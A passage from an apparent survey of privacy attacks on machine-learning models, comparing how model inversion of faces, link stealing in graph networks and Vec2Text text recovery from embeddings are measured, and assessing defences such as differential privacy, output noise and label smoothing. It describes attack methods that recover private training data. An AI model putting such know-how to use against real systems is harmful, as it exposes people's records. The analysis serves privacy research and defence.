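GMI recovered 46 percent of people on the most vulnerable of three networks, link stealing reached an AUC of 0.959 on Citeseer, and Vec2Text recovered 92 percent of short Wikipedia passages. These figures measure different things, so they do not show that links are the easiest to recover and faces the hardest. The first counts people whom a judge network recognises, the second compares pairs of nodes, and the third counts texts. Guessing would score about 0.1 percent on the first measure (there are 1,000 people), 0.5 on the second and practically zero on the third.

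The choice of measure matters even within one domain. GMI's success rises from 46 to 76 percent if the judge network's five best guesses count instead of only its first. Given a blurred photograph of the victim, GMI recovered the right person 43 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent on the same classifier for a method that used only public faces. The difference was much smaller by a standard measure of pixel error, with 22.0 decibels for GMI and 20.8 for the other method, which means that GMI's average squared error was only about a quarter lower.

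A reconstructed face that fails the identity test can still reveal attributes of the person, such as sex. Zhang and colleagues checked whether reconstructions made without a damaged photograph showed the right attributes. GMI's reconstructions showed the correct sex 74 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the method that used only public faces.

For text, researchers often report BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words the two texts share, alongside exact match and the F1 score for tokens. Morris and colleagues report these results for their strongest attack on Wikipedia and web passages, and for Vec2Text on clinical notes:

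| Text and embedding model | Average length | Exact match | BLEU | Token F1 | Similarity of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92% | 97 | 99 | 0.99 |
| Web passages, OpenAI's ada-002 | 32 tokens | 61% | 83 | 96 | 0.99 |
| Web passages, OpenAI's ada-002 | 81 tokens | 8% | 55 | 84 | 0.99 |
| Clinical notes, GTR-base | 32 tokens | 26% | 56 | 81 | 0.98 |

The last column compares the embeddings of the true and recovered texts. It's the only measure in the table that an attacker can compute, and it hardly changes while exact match falls from 92 to 8 percent.

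Exact match can also understate the harm, because the name and diagnosis in a clinical note may matter far more to the patient than the rest. Vec2Text recovered the patient's full name in 89 percent of the clinical notes, more than three times as often as it recovered the whole note.

Exact match also falls with length even if the attacker recovers each token equally well. If every token in the web passages had the same independent chance of being right, the 61 percent at 32 tokens would imply about 28 percent at 81 tokens. The actual figure was 8 percent, a larger drop than this effect explains. One likely reason is that a vector of the same size has to represent more text, but the two results also come from separately trained attacks.

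Different measures can rank the same embedding models in opposite orders. Elaasar and Lopes tested three models on paraphrased instructions. Mistral's model had a higher exact-match rate than GTR-base (12.6 against 8.1 percent) but a much lower BLEU score (13.8 against 24.4). Which of the two appears less revealing therefore depends on the measure.

Results can differ widely even when the attack, the embedding model and the measure are the same. Elaasar and Lopes recovered only 9 percent of Wikipedia passages exactly from GTR-base, compared with the 92 percent that Morris and colleagues reported, even though their passages were only 60 to 80 characters long. They trained the attack on web passages instead of Wikipedia and used at most five correction rounds without a beam search, while the original attack used 50 rounds with a beam search. These differences could easily explain most of the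 gap, so the lower figure doesn't show that GTR-base has become safer.

#### A high AUC when links are rare

As the estimate for Citeseer showed, an attack with a high AUC can still flag far more false links than real ones. An invented example shows how this imbalance depends on the size of the graph. A social network has 1,000 members with an average of five friends each, or 2,500 friendships. An attack marks each pair of members as likely or unlikely friends, and it marks 98 percent of the real friends and 2 percent of the other pairs as likely. A random pair of friends then ranks above a random pair of strangers 96.04 percent of the time and ties with it 3.92 percent of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.98.

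The table shows how many of the attacker's suspicions are correct in three settings:

| Pairs tested | Friends marked as likely | Others marked as likely | Share of suspicions that are correct | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 friends and 2,500 other pairs | 2,450 | 50 | 98% | 0.98 |
| All pairs among 1,000 members | 2,450 | 9,940 | 20% | 0.98 |
| All pairs among 10,000 members with five friends each | 24,500 | 999,400 | 2.4% | 0.98 |

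The attack's *precision* is the share of its suspicions that are correct. It falls as the network grows because the number of strangers grows much faster than the number of friends. The balanced test sets used by He and colleagues correspond to the first setting, but real graphs can be extremely sparse. The YouTube network in Zhou and colleagues' list of datasets has about 1.13 million nodes and 2.99 million links, so only about one pair in 214,000 is linked.

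Two attacks with the same AUC can also pose very different risks. Suppose a second attack marks only friends in the smaller network as likely, and finds 96 percent of them. Its AUC is also 0.98, because it gives the remaining 4 percent the same score as strangers. But all 2,400 of its positive predictions are correct, while four in five of the first attack's are wrong.

Zhou and colleagues' survey recommends average precision when links are rare. This measure averages the precision as the attacker lowers the threshold to find more links. Across all pairs in the smaller network, the first attack has an average precision of 0.19 and the second 0.96. On a test set with equal numbers of friends and strangers, the figures are 0.97 and 0.98, so changing the measure helps only if the test also keeps links as rare as they are in the network.

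### What MIBench standardises

Common procedures can remove some of these differences. MIBench, a benchmark and toolbox, runs attacks and defences through the same stages of data preparation, attack, defence and evaluation. According to the survey by Zhou and colleagues, its results are based on matched target models and auxiliary data. This should prevent discrepancies like the four different success rates, from 18 to 28 percent, reported for GMI on nominally the same test.

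MIBench covers only images. Graph and text versions could standardise tests within each domain, but a benchmark for all three would need rules for deciding when attackers have equivalent resources. It is hard to say how many photographs of strangers would help an attacker as much as half the links in a private graph, or how a search step compares with a query.

A shared measure would be difficult too. Wen and colleagues' *SoK* requires a measure of reconstruction to be numerical, be consistent, show how closely each reconstruction matches a particular record, and show how much of the dataset the attacker recovered. Identity accuracy fails the last two. The judge network doesn't compare the reconstruction with a particular photograph, and GMI returns one image per person although the training set has about 30 of each, so even complete success would leave about 29 of every 30 photographs unrecovered.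 AUC doesn't show how many links the attacker finds at an acceptable rate of false ones. Exact match comes closest to meeting all four, but it scores a text with one missing comma the same as a completely wrong text.

### Harm, realism and a fair comparison

A shared table can make very different threats look alike. A link in Citeseer is a citation that anyone can look up, while a link in a social network might expose a secret relationship. Elaasar and Lopes recovered 47.4 percent of health-related texts exactly from OpenAI's embeddings, but these were general instructions containing words such as "symptom" or "diagnosis", not patients' records.

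The attackers also differ in how realistic they are. Many organisations store embeddings with outside companies, and Morris and colleagues point out that these organisations often use the same few large models, so a thief could probably query the model that produced the stolen embeddings. GMI's attacker has a private face classifier's parameters and, in the main test, public photographs from the same collection as the private ones, and few real attackers are likely to have both.

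The table does leave out harm, so nobody should use it to rank threats. But without it, readers would probably compare the success figures, which are an even worse guide to harm. The columns help readers judge how realistic an attack is, which depends on the organisation as well as the attack. Suppose a hospital stores embeddings of its notes with an outside company but runs the embedding model on its own servers. The interface column shows that a thief who copies the embeddings still lacks the query access to the model that Vec2Text needs. The hospital would then have to ask whether the thief could get the same model some other way, and how disclosure would affect its patients.

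A fair comparison needs more detail than the table has room for. For each attack, researchers should report:

- everything the attacker observes, and the number of queries before and during the attack
- the source and amount of auxiliary data, with a second result for data that match poorly
- the cost of preparation and the cost per victim, in queries, GPU-hours and elapsed time, with the number of victims
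- whether the result is an average or the best of several attempts, and how much it varies between runs
- how well the same attacker does without the model
- a measure of overall accuracy and a measure of the sensitive part, such as the name in a medical note
- for links, the precision when linked pairs are as rare as in the real graph

None of the studies in the table meets every item on the list, and newer work also has gaps. Elaasar and Lopes report training times and hardware in detail, but they trained each attack only once and didn't measure how often it recovered names or other sensitive details. They also didn't run the attacks without the embedding, so they can't separate what the embedding revealed from what a language model would have guessed.

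Even complete reports wouldn't make an AUC comparable with an exact-match rate. Researchers could still make the same change in each domain, such as halving the auxiliary data or hiding the scores, and compare that domain's results before and after. He and colleagues' shadow datasets and the two Vec2Text tests at different lengths come close to this design. For faces, Zhang and colleagues have already tested a tenfold cut in the number of people in the public data. A matching test for Vec2Text would train it on 500,000 passages instead of 5 million, with the same embedding model and number of correction rounds.

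## How much the model adds to what the attacker knew

A language model might have guessed some of the words that Elaasar and Lopes recovered, even without the embeddings. The same doubt applies to other attacks. Someone who guesses that a retired man at a heart clinic takes a blood thinner may well be right, but the guess isn't a leak if they could have made it before the clinic released a model.

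### Leakage as a gain over the baseline

The *baseline without the model* is the best result an attacker could get from prior knowledge alone. Leakage is the improvement on that baseline once the attacker also sees what the model exposes. In bits:

I(S; O | K) = H(S | K) − H(S | O, K)

S is the secret, such as a gene, a link or a photograph. O is what the attacker observes, such as scores, an embedding or parameters. K is the attacker's prior knowledge, and the vertical bar means "given". H measures uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The formula is the attacker's uncertainty about S before observing O, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

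In the earlier clinic example, the attacker starts with a probability of 0.3 that the patient has the condition, which corresponds to 0.88 bits of uncertainty. The detailed output removes 0.24 bits on average. An attacker who was already 99 percent sure would gain only 0.01 bits from the same output.

Prior knowledge can also make an output more revealing. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of its ten employees. Someone who already knows nine of the salaries can calculate the tenth exactly, while someone who knows none learns little about any one person.

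Researchers can rarely calculate I(S; O | K), because they would need a probability for every possible secret. Instead they give two attackers the same prior knowledge, let only one use the model, and compare their success. This comparison can miss small leaks. The clinic's coarser output removes 0.02 bits of uncertainty but never changes the attacker's best guess, so accuracy stays the same.

The comparison also depends on how well the researchers design both attackers, because a weak attack makes the leak look smaller than it is and a weak baseline makes it look larger. An attack that does worse than its baseline is poorly designed, since the attacker could have ignored the model and matched the baseline.

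### Whether attribute inference is only imputation

In statistics, *imputation* means estimating missing values in data from the known ones. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, argue that this is all most attribute inference attacks do. These attacks assume that the attacker already knows a good deal about the population, and someone with that knowledge can estimate a person's missing attribute from their other attributes without using the model under attack. An attack is therefore evidence of a leak only if it does better than imputation by someone with the same data.

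They tested this on Texas hospital records and US census records. One neural network predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000 a year. Each was trained on 50,000 records. Three black-box attacks, including their own version of the one from *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, were less accurate in three of four tests than always guessing the most common value.

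Average accuracy can hide a serious risk to a few people, so Jayaraman and Evans also asked each attacker to search 10,000 training records and choose the 100 people most likely to belong to a minority group. The group was Hispanic patients in the hospital data (28 percent of records) and Asian people in the census data (6 percent). Attackers had 5,000, 500 or 50 other records from the same population. The table shows the share of the 100 choices that were correct.

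| Attacker | Hospital, 5,000 records | Hospital, 500 | Hospital, 50 | Census, 5,000 records | Census, 500 | Census, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% | 91% | 25% | 55% |
| Black-box attack alone | 28% | 28% | 28% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Black-box attack with imputation | 60% | 42% | 33% | 89% | 27% | 60% |
| White-box attack alone | 49% | 52% | 47% | 85% | 82% | 67% |
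| White-box attack with imputation | 64% | 51% | 50% | 87% | 85% | 73% |

The black-box attack fills in the minority value for each candidate and checks how confident the model is in the known outcome. Alone, it did no better than choosing at random. Adding it to imputation made little difference, and most of the small gains were within the margin of error.

The white-box attack, which Jayaraman and Evans designed for this study, found more. It uses records with known values to find the ten neurons whose activity best tracks the minority value, then ranks the candidates by those neurons' activity. An attacker with 5,000 records gained almost nothing from it, but for an attacker with only 50 hospital records, combining it with imputation raised the share of correct choices from 24 to 50 percent.

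Some of these gains partly reflect a weak baseline. On the census data, imputation did much worse with 500 records than with 50. An attacker with 500 could throw away 450 of them and expect imputation to score about 55 percent instead of 25. The white-box attack's real advantage at that size is therefore at most about 30 percentage points, half the gap shown in the table.

The model can expose particular people even when the averages match. With 5,000 hospital records, imputation gave an average of 76 candidates a probability of 30 percent or less of being Hispanic, while the white-box attack gave them a score above 0.9. About 39 of them were Hispanic. The attack was right about only half of these patients, but the model clearly added to what imputation could infer about them.

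### Learning about a population and learning about a person

A model can help an attacker guess someone's ethnicity without having memorised anything about that person. To check for memorisation, Jayaraman and Evans retrained the model without the roughly 39 exposed patients. On average, 23 of them were still exposed, and another 11 patients became exposed. The attack seems to rely mostly on patterns the model learned from patients in general.

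An attack's gain over the baseline has two parts:

- **population part:** success on people outside the training set, minus the baseline
- **individual part:** success on people in the training set, minus success on people outside it

In the warfarin study, only about 3 of the 22 percentage points were specific to individual patients. Wen and colleagues' *SoK* measures memorisation similarly, by leaving one record out of training and checking whether the model's label for that record changes.

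Some researchers don't consider population inference a privacy breach. On their view, a study showing that a gene affects drug doses is science, even if it helps an insurer guess something about people who never took part. Jayaraman and Evans agree that a model adds no risk if the population's statistics are already public. But often they aren't, and any harm from an accurate guess is the same whether or not the person's record was in the training set.

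Someone worried about the individual part can refuse to contribute their data, but this does not reduce the population part. The model's owner can reduce that part only by limiting access to the model or limiting what it discloses.

### Applying the test to graphs

An attacker can sometimes predict links well without the model. On the Cora citation network, comparing papers' features alone gives an AUC of 0.781. If an attacker with those features reached 0.80 by using the model, the gain would be about 0.02, although a comparison with random guessing would suggest 0.30. A fair test is to train a good link predictor on everything the attacker already has, then measure how much it improves when the model's outputs are added. Wu and colleagues made a comparison of this kind on inductive models and still found a gain.

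In *Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?* (2023), Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues ran the imputation test on node attributes. Their main method without the model fills in missing values from those of neighbouring nodes, restores the values the attacker already knows, and repeats. The version with the model also submits the estimates to the model, finalises the estimate for the node with the most confident prediction, and then works through the rest.

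For yes-or-no attributes, having the model didn't help an attacker who knew none of the sensitive values. Methods that didn't use the model did better, by at most 4 percent. When the attacker knew half of the sensitive values, the model improved the neighbour-based method. The paper's results section reports a gain of 21 percent on Cora, but its conclusion attributes a gain of the same size to the attacker's extra knowledge, so it's unclear how much the model contributed. For numerical attributes, the neighbour-based method with the model had the lowest error on PubMed and the highest on LastFM, a social network.

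In Olatunji and colleagues' results, these black-box attacks usually gain little over imputation. The attacks rely on the model being more confident when the estimate is right, but a wrong value can also raise its confidence by making a node look more typical of its class. A better attack might recover more, as the white-box attack did on the hospital records, so the results don't establish the researchers' broader conclusion that black-box access generally reveals no more than imputation does.

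### Reconstructed faces that fool the judge

For faces, random guessing is a very low baseline. A reconstruction can beat it without looking like the victim, because the attack tends to exploit the judge network's mistakes. Ho and colleagues gave judge networks reconstructions that Gemini had rejected as the wrong person. For comparison, they gave the same networks random photographs of strangers, each paired with a random name from the private data.

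| Attack and private data | Judge network | Rejected reconstructions that the judge accepted | Strangers' photographs that the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | InceptionV3 | 89% | 0.9% |
| PPA, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 74% | 0.2% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | FaceNet112 | 98% | 0% |

The judges were good at rejecting ordinary strangers, so their errors don't come from a general tendency to accept the wrong person. The attack can end up exploiting the target model's weaknesses, and a judge trained on the same photographs for the same task is likely to share many of them.

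Ho and colleagues connect these images to *Type I adversarial examples*, which look completely different to a person but get the same label from the classifier. In the better-known Type II examples, a change too small to notice makes the classifier assign a different label.

These error rates assume that Gemini's judgements are correct. When human judgement is the reference instead, the standard judge accepted 44 percent of the false reconstructions, which is bad but far below the 99 percent that Ho and colleagues report for the worst set-up. Gemini makes mistakes too. Four people assessed each of 300 reconstructions, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95 percent of the images that people accepted and 23 percent of those they rejected, although another table in the same paper gives the second figure as 15 percent.

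Gemini is lenient, so the true success rate may be even lower than the one it gives. In the set-up where the success rate fell from 91 to 28 percent, only about 8 to 17 percent of the images would be real likenesses if Gemini's error rates were the same as in the human comparison. This estimate is rough because the error rates come from a mixture of attacks.

The gap was largest for IF-GMI with a generator trained on faces in artworks. The judge network accepted 72.5 percent of the reconstructions, while Gemini accepted 1.6 percent. This gap also casts doubt on the 75 percent success rate that Struppek and colleagues reported for PPA with a generator trained on art.

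Judge networks can also miss real leaks. In one test of KEDMI, the judge rejected 56 percent of the images that Gemini accepted. And they can make a defence seem much more effective than it is. When researchers trained only the later layers of a face classifier on the private photographs, PPA's success rate fell from 85 to 34 percent when measured by the judge, but only from 29 to 25 percent when measured by Gemini.

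### When many training sets fit the same model

A reconstruction can look convincing simply because the generator produces convincing faces. An attacker without a generator has a different problem, because many sets of images may fit the same model equally well. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for a 2022 attack by Haim and colleagues that recovers training images from the parameters of a small two-class network.

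Under certain conditions, training pushes such a network toward parameters θ that satisfy

θ = sum over i of λᵢyᵢ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its class (1 or −1), Φ is the network's output and ∇Φ is the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters θ. Each λᵢ is a non-negative coefficient. The attacker knows θ and searches for values of xᵢ and λᵢ that make the two sides equal.

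The true training images solve this equation, but so do many others. In a two-layer network, the gradient changes linearly with an image as long as the same neurons stay active. The attacker can therefore split an image in two without changing the sum. For example, if images were single numbers, an image at 3 with a weight of 2 could be split into images at 2 and 4, each with a weight of 1. The attacker could also merge two images into one in the same way.

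Refael and colleagues prove that if the training data never vary in some directions, there are false solutions in which every image is arbitrarily far from all the real ones. This condition holds if, for example, the corner pixels are black in every training image.

They also tested whether the attack ends up at these false solutions in practice. They trained a network on 500 artificial points at distance 1 from the origin, then started the search at different distances from the origin. Every run fitted the equation about equally well, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting distance moved away from 1. In another test, they added a constant to every pixel of ordinary photographs before training. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions showed only vague traces of the training images, and with a shift of 5 they showed nothing recognisable.

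The parameters may still be unsafe to release, because anyone attacking an ordinary image classifier knows the normal range of pixel values, and Haim and colleagues' attack worked with that knowledge. As with the average salary, an output that is useless to one attacker can be revealing to another who knows more. The proofs also cover only two-layer networks and this one kind of attack.

### The attacker who knows every record but one

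*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who, like the person who knows nine of the ten salaries, is missing only one record. This *informed adversary* has the model's parameters, the training procedure and every other training record.

For simple models such as linear and logistic regression, this attacker can usually calculate the missing record exactly. Training ends when the gradients of the loss over all the records add up to zero, so the missing record z must satisfy

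∇c(z, θ) = − sum over the known records z′ of ∇c(z′, θ)

where c is the loss on one record. The attacker can compute the right-hand side and solve for z. This works even if the model hasn't overfitted.

Neural networks have no such formula, so the attacker instead trains thousands of models, each on the known records plus a different stand-in for the missing one. The attacker then trains a separate network to reconstruct the stand-in image from a model's parameters.

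Balle and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images from each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Their baseline was the closest match to the missing image among those the attacker already had. This is generous, because nobody could pick the closest match without seeing the missing image. The table shows the average squared error per pixel, so lower is better for the attacker.

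| What the attacker has | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: closest known image | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| Parameters | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Logits only | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| Parameters, but not their random starting values | 0.070 | 0.093 |

With the parameters, the attacker produced reconstructions much closer to the missing image than anything the attacker already had. K includes the rest of the training set, so the attacker already knows most of what could be learned from the model about the population. The improvement therefore comes almost entirely from information about the missing record.

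The attack depends heavily on knowing the starting values. Without them, even an attacker who knew all the other records did worse than the baseline (last row). But these values aren't always secret, since a company that adapts a public model to its own data starts from parameters anyone can download.

### What differential privacy promises

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set E of possible models,

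P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

A small ε means swapping one record barely changes the chance of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no result becomes more than about 11 percent more likely. Anyone who studies the model would therefore reach nearly the same conclusions about you if someone else's record had replaced yours.

The definition compares datasets that share every record but one, and the limit must hold whatever the shared records are, so it holds even if the attacker knows all of them. A guarantee that depended on the attacker not knowing those records could fail as soon as another organisation leaked its data. Balle and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that a procedure must be differentially private if it sufficiently limits exact reconstruction for every possible pair of candidate records.

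The strength of the protection depends on what the attacker is trying to learn. Suppose δ is zero and the attacker has narrowed the missing record down to two candidates they consider equally likely. After seeing the model, their confidence in either candidate can be at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). That is 73 percent for ε = 1 and 99.995 percent for ε = 10, so ε = 10 gives almost no protection in this case.

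Reconstructing a whole record is harder. Balle and colleagues prove that if the best guess without the model succeeds with probability κ, no attack can succeed with probability above κe^ε. If κ is one in a billion, the limit is about 1 in 45,000 even with ε = 10. But if the attacker has narrowed the record down to 100 equally likely candidates, κ is 0.01, and at the same ε the formula gives a value above 1, so it doesn't limit the attack.

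Their experiments fit this result. On MNIST, even a large ε stopped the reconstruction attack. With stronger privacy, the attack produced realistic digits that looked nothing like the missing ones, so a realistic image isn't evidence that the model leaked the missing digit.

Differential privacy does not guarantee that a model will hide facts about the population. Jayaraman and Evans retrained their hospital model with ε = 1 and gave the attacker 5,000 records. The white-box attack alone was right about 49 percent of the people it chose from the training set and 48 percent of those it chose from outside it. The individual part of the gain was therefore about 1 percentage point, as expected from the definition of differential privacy. But when the attacker had only 50 records, the same attack still beat imputation by 22 percentage points, 46 percent to 24 percent.

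### When real attackers know less

Few real attackers know every record but one. Knowing less can't improve an attacker's best possible success rate, but it can increase how much they learn from the model. In the original hospital test, the white-box attack with imputation added 2 percentage points for an attacker with 5,000 records and 26 for one with 50, though the attacker with 5,000 still did best.

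A developer who tests only against an informed adversary could therefore miss most of what an ordinary attacker would gain. The developer could also overstate the risk, because a leak that requires knowing every other record, such as one from an average salary, may give an outsider nothing. A hospital worried about insurers could estimate which records an insurer is likely to hold, then measure how well someone with those records can guess a diagnosis with and without the model. It should run the test on patients inside and outside the training set, because differential privacy can reduce only the difference between the two groups.

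## What the taxonomy says about defences and legal tests

Differential privacy and the many other defences each remove something an attacker could use. A company can return less in each answer, train its model to retain less, or add noise to what it releases. A defence has no effect on an attacker who never needed what it removes. Defences also tend to make models less accurate, so a drop in attack success means little unless the defended model's accuracy is also reported.

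### Outputs: rounding, labels only and noise

If a service rounds its scores to one decimal place, 0.30 and 0.32 both become 0.3, so an attacker who changes an image slightly can't tell whether the change helped. Returning only the label hides more without changing any prediction, but users lose the scores. Neither step stops an attacker who needs only labels. BREP-MI recovers faces from labels almost as well as RLB-MI does from scores. On graphs, Wu and colleagues found that labels reveal nearly as much about links as scores do.

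Noise can mislead an attacker without changing the predicted class. *How Feasible is Augmenting Fake Nodes with Learnable Features as a Counter-strategy* (Mostafiz, Karim and Bertino, 2025) gives an example with three nodes, whose scores are (0.3, 0.7), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.6). Only the first and third are linked. An attacker who treats any pair closer than 0.2 as linked picks only that pair. If the model returned (0.13, 0.87), (0.35, 0.65) and (0.45, 0.55) instead, every node would keep its class, but the attacker would pick the second and third. The paper's defence tries to produce this effect by adding fake nodes to the training graph. *GRID* (2025) disguises links in the scores and guarantees a level of model utility, but that guarantee does not limit what an attacker can learn.

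The survey by Zhou and colleagues describes two defences against inverse networks. One makes the score lists for different inputs more alike. On FaceScrub faces, it raised the squared reconstruction error from 0.0114 to 0.0448 and lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 percent. The other adds noise chosen to mislead an inverse network and keeps the predicted label, so accuracy doesn't change. But the error is only 0.0271 against an attacker who adapts to the noise.

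One defence for text embeddings replaces only the first number in each embedding with a code for the language. This cut the attack's BLEU score from 61.6 to 4.7, while search quality stayed the same. The other numbers still hold nearly all the information, so an attacker who trains on the altered embeddings could probably undo much of the protection.

### Hiding small changes at prediction time

*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for services that return only labels. For each query, the service adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the class predicted most often. Small changes to the input then rarely change the answer, which removes the signal that BREP-MI uses.

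The method can come with a guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, then the label stays the same for any change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The service estimates the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee can fail with some small probability α. Someone who sees the label and must guess which of two inputs within that distance produced it can be right at most 50 + 50α percent of the time, or 50.5 percent for α = 0.01.

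The protected distance can be tiny, though. With σ = 0.05, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.064. Spread evenly over the 12,288 values of a 64-by-64 colour image, a change of that size alters each value by less than 0.0006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two photographs of the same face differ by far more. The guarantee also concerns the input to a single query, so it doesn't limit what an attacker can learn about the training set from thousands of queries.

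The evidence against inversion is therefore mainly experimental. Jin and colleagues ran BREP-MI against a face classifier that returned a label for every query, without checking whether the guarantee applied:

| Defence | Model accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |
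| Differentially private training, little noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| Differentially private training, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Occasional random labels | 95.4% | 71% |

The paper's headline result, a 4 percent success rate, requires σ = 0.10, which lowers accuracy further. Each query in these tests also took 100 runs of the model. The privately trained models had an ε above three million, which is far too large for the formal privacy guarantee to be meaningful, so the paper compares against noisy training rather than useful differential privacy.

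Jin and colleagues used the attack's recommended settings, so the results don't show how well an attacker who adapts to the defence would do. They also found that the defence prevents model stealing only by making the original model worse. LOKT, which attacks a stolen copy of the model, may therefore get around the defence. An attacker with the parameters can run the model without the noise the defence adds.

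### Internals: what the model retains

Other defences change the model's parameters, so they can also help against white-box attackers. BiDO trains a classifier so that its hidden representations depend less on the input and more on the correct label. LoFt limits the number of independent directions in which a model's hidden representations can vary.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues tested BiDO and LoFt against PPA. On FaceScrub, BiDO reduced the attack's success from 86 to 49 percent and the model's accuracy from 96 to 93 percent. LoFt did better, reducing them to 25 and 95 percent. On CelebA, both defences cut the attack's success from 73 to about 20 percent, but BiDO lowered accuracy from 92 to 82 percent and LoFt lowered it to 75. LoFt's protection depends on how strictly it limits the number of dimensions in which the representation can vary. The survey by Zhou and colleagues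 reports that, in the original tests, LoFt cut one attack's success on FaceScrub from 82 to 13 percent, but only to 78 percent when the representation could vary in 512 dimensions.

These methods can't remove everything private. A face classifier has to retain the features that distinguish one person from another, and the attacker wants those same features.

MC-GPB applies the same idea to graphs by penalising hidden representations that depend on the links. Zhou and colleagues observed that graph networks learn more about the links early in training and then gradually lose some of that information, and they designed MC-GPB to encourage that later loss. On Cora, the survey reports that a simple similarity attack's AUC fell from 0.766 to 0.706, with a 3 percent relative drop in accuracy. With the same setting, the relative drop in accuracy was 16.8 percent on the graph of US airports. In their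 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues add a version for graphs in which linked nodes tend to differ.

MC-GPB can't hide links that an attacker can already infer from the nodes' features. On Cora, comparing features alone identifies links better than the similarity attack did even without the defence.

### Links: noise on graph embeddings

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GRASP*, found that adding separate random noise to each node's embedding often hides links poorly. The noise makes linked nodes look less alike, but the attacker needs only the ranking of pairs by similarity, and most linked pairs still rank above unlinked ones.

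Their defence randomly gives each node either its own noise or a noise vector shared with other nodes. The shared vector makes unlinked nodes look more alike. For instance, the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (2, 2) to both gives (3, 2) and (2, 3), with a similarity of 0.92. Separate noise can make nodes look less alike. If two nodes both have the embedding (1, 0), adding (0, 2) to one and (0, −2) to the other lowers their similarity from 1 to −0.6.

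The table gives the attack's AUC, followed by the model's accuracy, for a graph convolutional network and noise with a standard deviation of 1:

| Graph | No noise | Separate noise | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.958; 87.8% | 0.900; 86.8% | 0.748; 87.5% |
| Citeseer | 0.981; 77.5% | 0.823; 73.2% | 0.662; 75.8% |
| Computer (products bought together) | 0.880; 92.4% | 0.862; 90.4% | 0.700; 90.1% |

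GRASP gives much more protection for a similar or smaller loss of accuracy, but the test attacker only compares embeddings, as if unaware of the defence. An attacker who knew about it could try to work out which nodes have the shared vector and subtract it, although GRASP makes this harder by rescaling the embeddings afterwards. The protection also seems limited because the predicted classes on Cora are right 87.5 percent of the time, and they probably still reveal a good deal about which papers cite each other.

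GRASP offers differential privacy for single links, but this guarantee is weaker against an attacker who wants to learn about many links at once. If ε = 1 for one link and δ = 0, changing ten of a person's links could make some results e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) found that existing methods for link-level differential privacy either fail to stop attacks on the whole graph or badly reduce accuracy. In *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations* (2026), Sahoo, Shivottam and Mishra reconstructed hidden graph structure from explanations even though the owner had added differentially private noise to them.

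Adding noise during training can harm accuracy just as much. In *Model Inversion Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (2022), differentially private training reduced the GraphMI attack's AUC to 0.60, but the model then classified only 48 percent of nodes correctly.

### Training: label smoothing and differential privacy

An ordinary classifier learns to give the correct class a score of 1 and every other class 0. Negative label smoothing, or NegLS, sets more extreme targets. With a smoothing factor of −0.05 and 530 people, the target is about 1.05 for the correct person and −0.0001 for each of the others. Scores can't reach these values, so training keeps pushing the model to be more confident.

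In tests by Zhang and colleagues, NegLS cut PPA's success on FaceScrub from 86 to 16 percent, while the model's accuracy fell from 96 to 92 percent. Like some other defences, NegLS works partly by making the model overconfident about strangers, which the accuracy figure does not measure. With a confidence threshold that accepts 95 percent of known faces, the ordinary model also accepted 19 percent of strangers, while the NegLS model accepted 98 percent, so a company could hardly use that threshold to control a door.

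An attacker with the parameters can also reduce the false confidence by dividing the logits by a constant before applying softmax. When Zhang and colleagues did this to an overconfident defended model, the predicted labels stayed the same but the attack's success rose from below 30 percent to 84 percent.

Differential privacy during training suits a different threat, the memorisation of individual records. The survey by Zhou and colleagues cites a test in which researchers inserted an invented secret into a language model's training text. With private training, a measure of how strongly the model favoured the secret fell from 31.0 to 2.8, while test loss rose by 8 percent. Common ways to reduce overfitting, such as stopping training early, had no effect. A person's typical appearance is harder to protect with differential privacy, because many photographs show it and the classifier depends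 on it.

### When the attacker adapts to the defence

Most tests of image defences run PPA with its published settings, even when the defence was designed to disrupt them. In October 2026, Smith and colleagues replaced PPA's loss with ordinary cross-entropy or a negatively smoothed version, and made the initial search steps ten times larger. The attacker used the same generator, parameters and target model as before.

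The table shows results for FaceScrub and a ResNet-152 network. The last column gives the best result among the original attack and the two new versions.

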